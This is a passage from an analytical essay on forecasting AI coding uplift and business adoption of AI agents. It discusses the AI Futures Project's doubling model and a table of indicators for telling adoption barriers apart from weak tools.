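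The AI Futures Project now forecasts from the speed-up itself, which it calls *coding uplift*. An uplift of 2 means that programmers at an AI company work twice as fast with AI as without it. Its simplest model assumes that the quantity (uplift − 1) keeps doubling at a fixed interval:

months until the target = interval × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. His target is an uplift of 20, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Reaching it from 2 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Reaching it from 1.04, a figure from METR's follow-up trial that Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower limit, takes nearly four years. His estimate of 2 relies partly on a survey in which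 Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, and METR's first trial showed how badly programmers can misjudge their own uplift.

The formula includes no figure for ordinary firms. The group's forecasts are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. FutureSearch, whose forecasters adapted the earlier *AI 2027* models, expected the milestone later because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The estimates have moved both earlier and later. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

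Narrow deployment still depends on broad deployment for money, because profits from customers have to pay for experiments and training, as *Inference Magazine* points out. If firms stopped buying AI, AI companies would have to rely on investors, who might lose patience as they do in the CFG scenario. Similarly, in Davidson's model, spending on AI research accelerates once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, because its economic potential is plain by then. Weak sales of assistants could therefore slow AI research, although by late 2026 revenue was growing too fast for this to be likely.

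The effects of a breakthrough also depend on broad deployment. Alexander's example of fast industrial change is Willow Run, a bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. *AI 2027* supposes that superintelligent AI could manage a similar change in one year, partly by working in special zones free of the usual regulations. Alexander says he is sceptical of that part. The zones would avoid a barrier that assistants and agents share, but creating them would need the consent of governments that have mostly been slow to change such rules.

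Assistant use in the wider economy is weak evidence about AI research, so forecasters should estimate adoption separately for each. Davidson warns that dangerous capabilities may not show up in economic statistics until long after companies have developed them.

### Which indicators tell the explanations apart

A useful indicator would have a different value depending on whether shared barriers or weak tools are holding firms back. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and each row starts again from 50/50.

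| What a forecaster sees | Chance under shared barriers | Chance under weak tool | Weak tool's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of seats keep rising | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| Spending per user doubles in a year | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| Firms leave agents unsupervised for twice as long as a year ago | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Use jumps within weeks of a better model's release | 10% | 50% | 83% |
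| New firms use agents far more than old ones | 60% | 20% | 25% |

Seat counts are among the easiest figures to find, but they are the least informative. A large organisation can buy seats for all its staff because of a discount, and sales would probably keep rising under either hypothesis.

Spending per user is a better measure because customers tend to pay more as a tool does more of their work. But a few programmers running many agents at once can raise the average, so the median user's spending would be more informative. The AI Futures Project uses total revenue in a similar way, and finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. Extending that trend assumes that better AI brings in more money as soon as it exists, so it is a threshold model with no separate delay.

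Task length can be measured in tests or in real use. METR measures the length of software tasks that agents can complete in tests, based on the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that, according to *AI 2027*. It would rise just as fast if barriers kept every firm from using the agents, so by itself it cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. How long firms let agents work on real tasks without a person checking is much more informative, because a firm lets an agent work unchecked only if it trusts the agent and its rules allow it. Few firms publish that figure.

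A jump in use after a model's release separates the hypotheses best. A release does not change laws, old records or staff habits, so a sudden rise suggests that the earlier model was not good enough. Codex use jumped in February 2026, although a new desktop app may explain part of the rise. A forecaster can remove some of this uncertainty by comparing industries after the same release. If programmers' use jumps and insurers' use does not, insurers either face barriers that programmers do not or need better agents. If insurers' use stayed flat through several releases while agents' results on insurance work kept improving, that would point to barriers.

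The gap in adoption between new and old firms points the other way. A new firm has no old routines to rebuild, so a wide gap suggests that routines hold the old firms back. If the tool were too weak, new firms would have little use for it either. The gap in software is wide, though probably narrower than Robbes and colleagues' sample of new projects suggests.

In software, the two most informative signs support different explanations. One favours weak tools by a ratio of 5, and the other favours shared barriers by a ratio of 3. If a forecaster treats them as independent, they combine to a ratio of about 1.7 in favour of weak tools. Starting from even odds, that gives shared barriers a probability of about 38%, compared with 17% if the forecaster uses only the first sign. The probability that half of firms will use agents by the chosen date is then 35% instead of 43%. Both explanations are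 probably right for different programmers. Weak tools held back programmers in general until 2025, and habits and old code have slowed established teams since.

The gap in use between new and established firms is less informative in regulated industries. A new insurer needs the same licence as an old one, so strict rules would keep use low in both and leave no gap, just as weak tools would. Forecasters can tell those two cases apart by comparing the same work in places with different rules. If insurers use agents for claims where the law allows it but not where the law requires a person's signature, the agents are already good enough and the rule is delaying their adoption.
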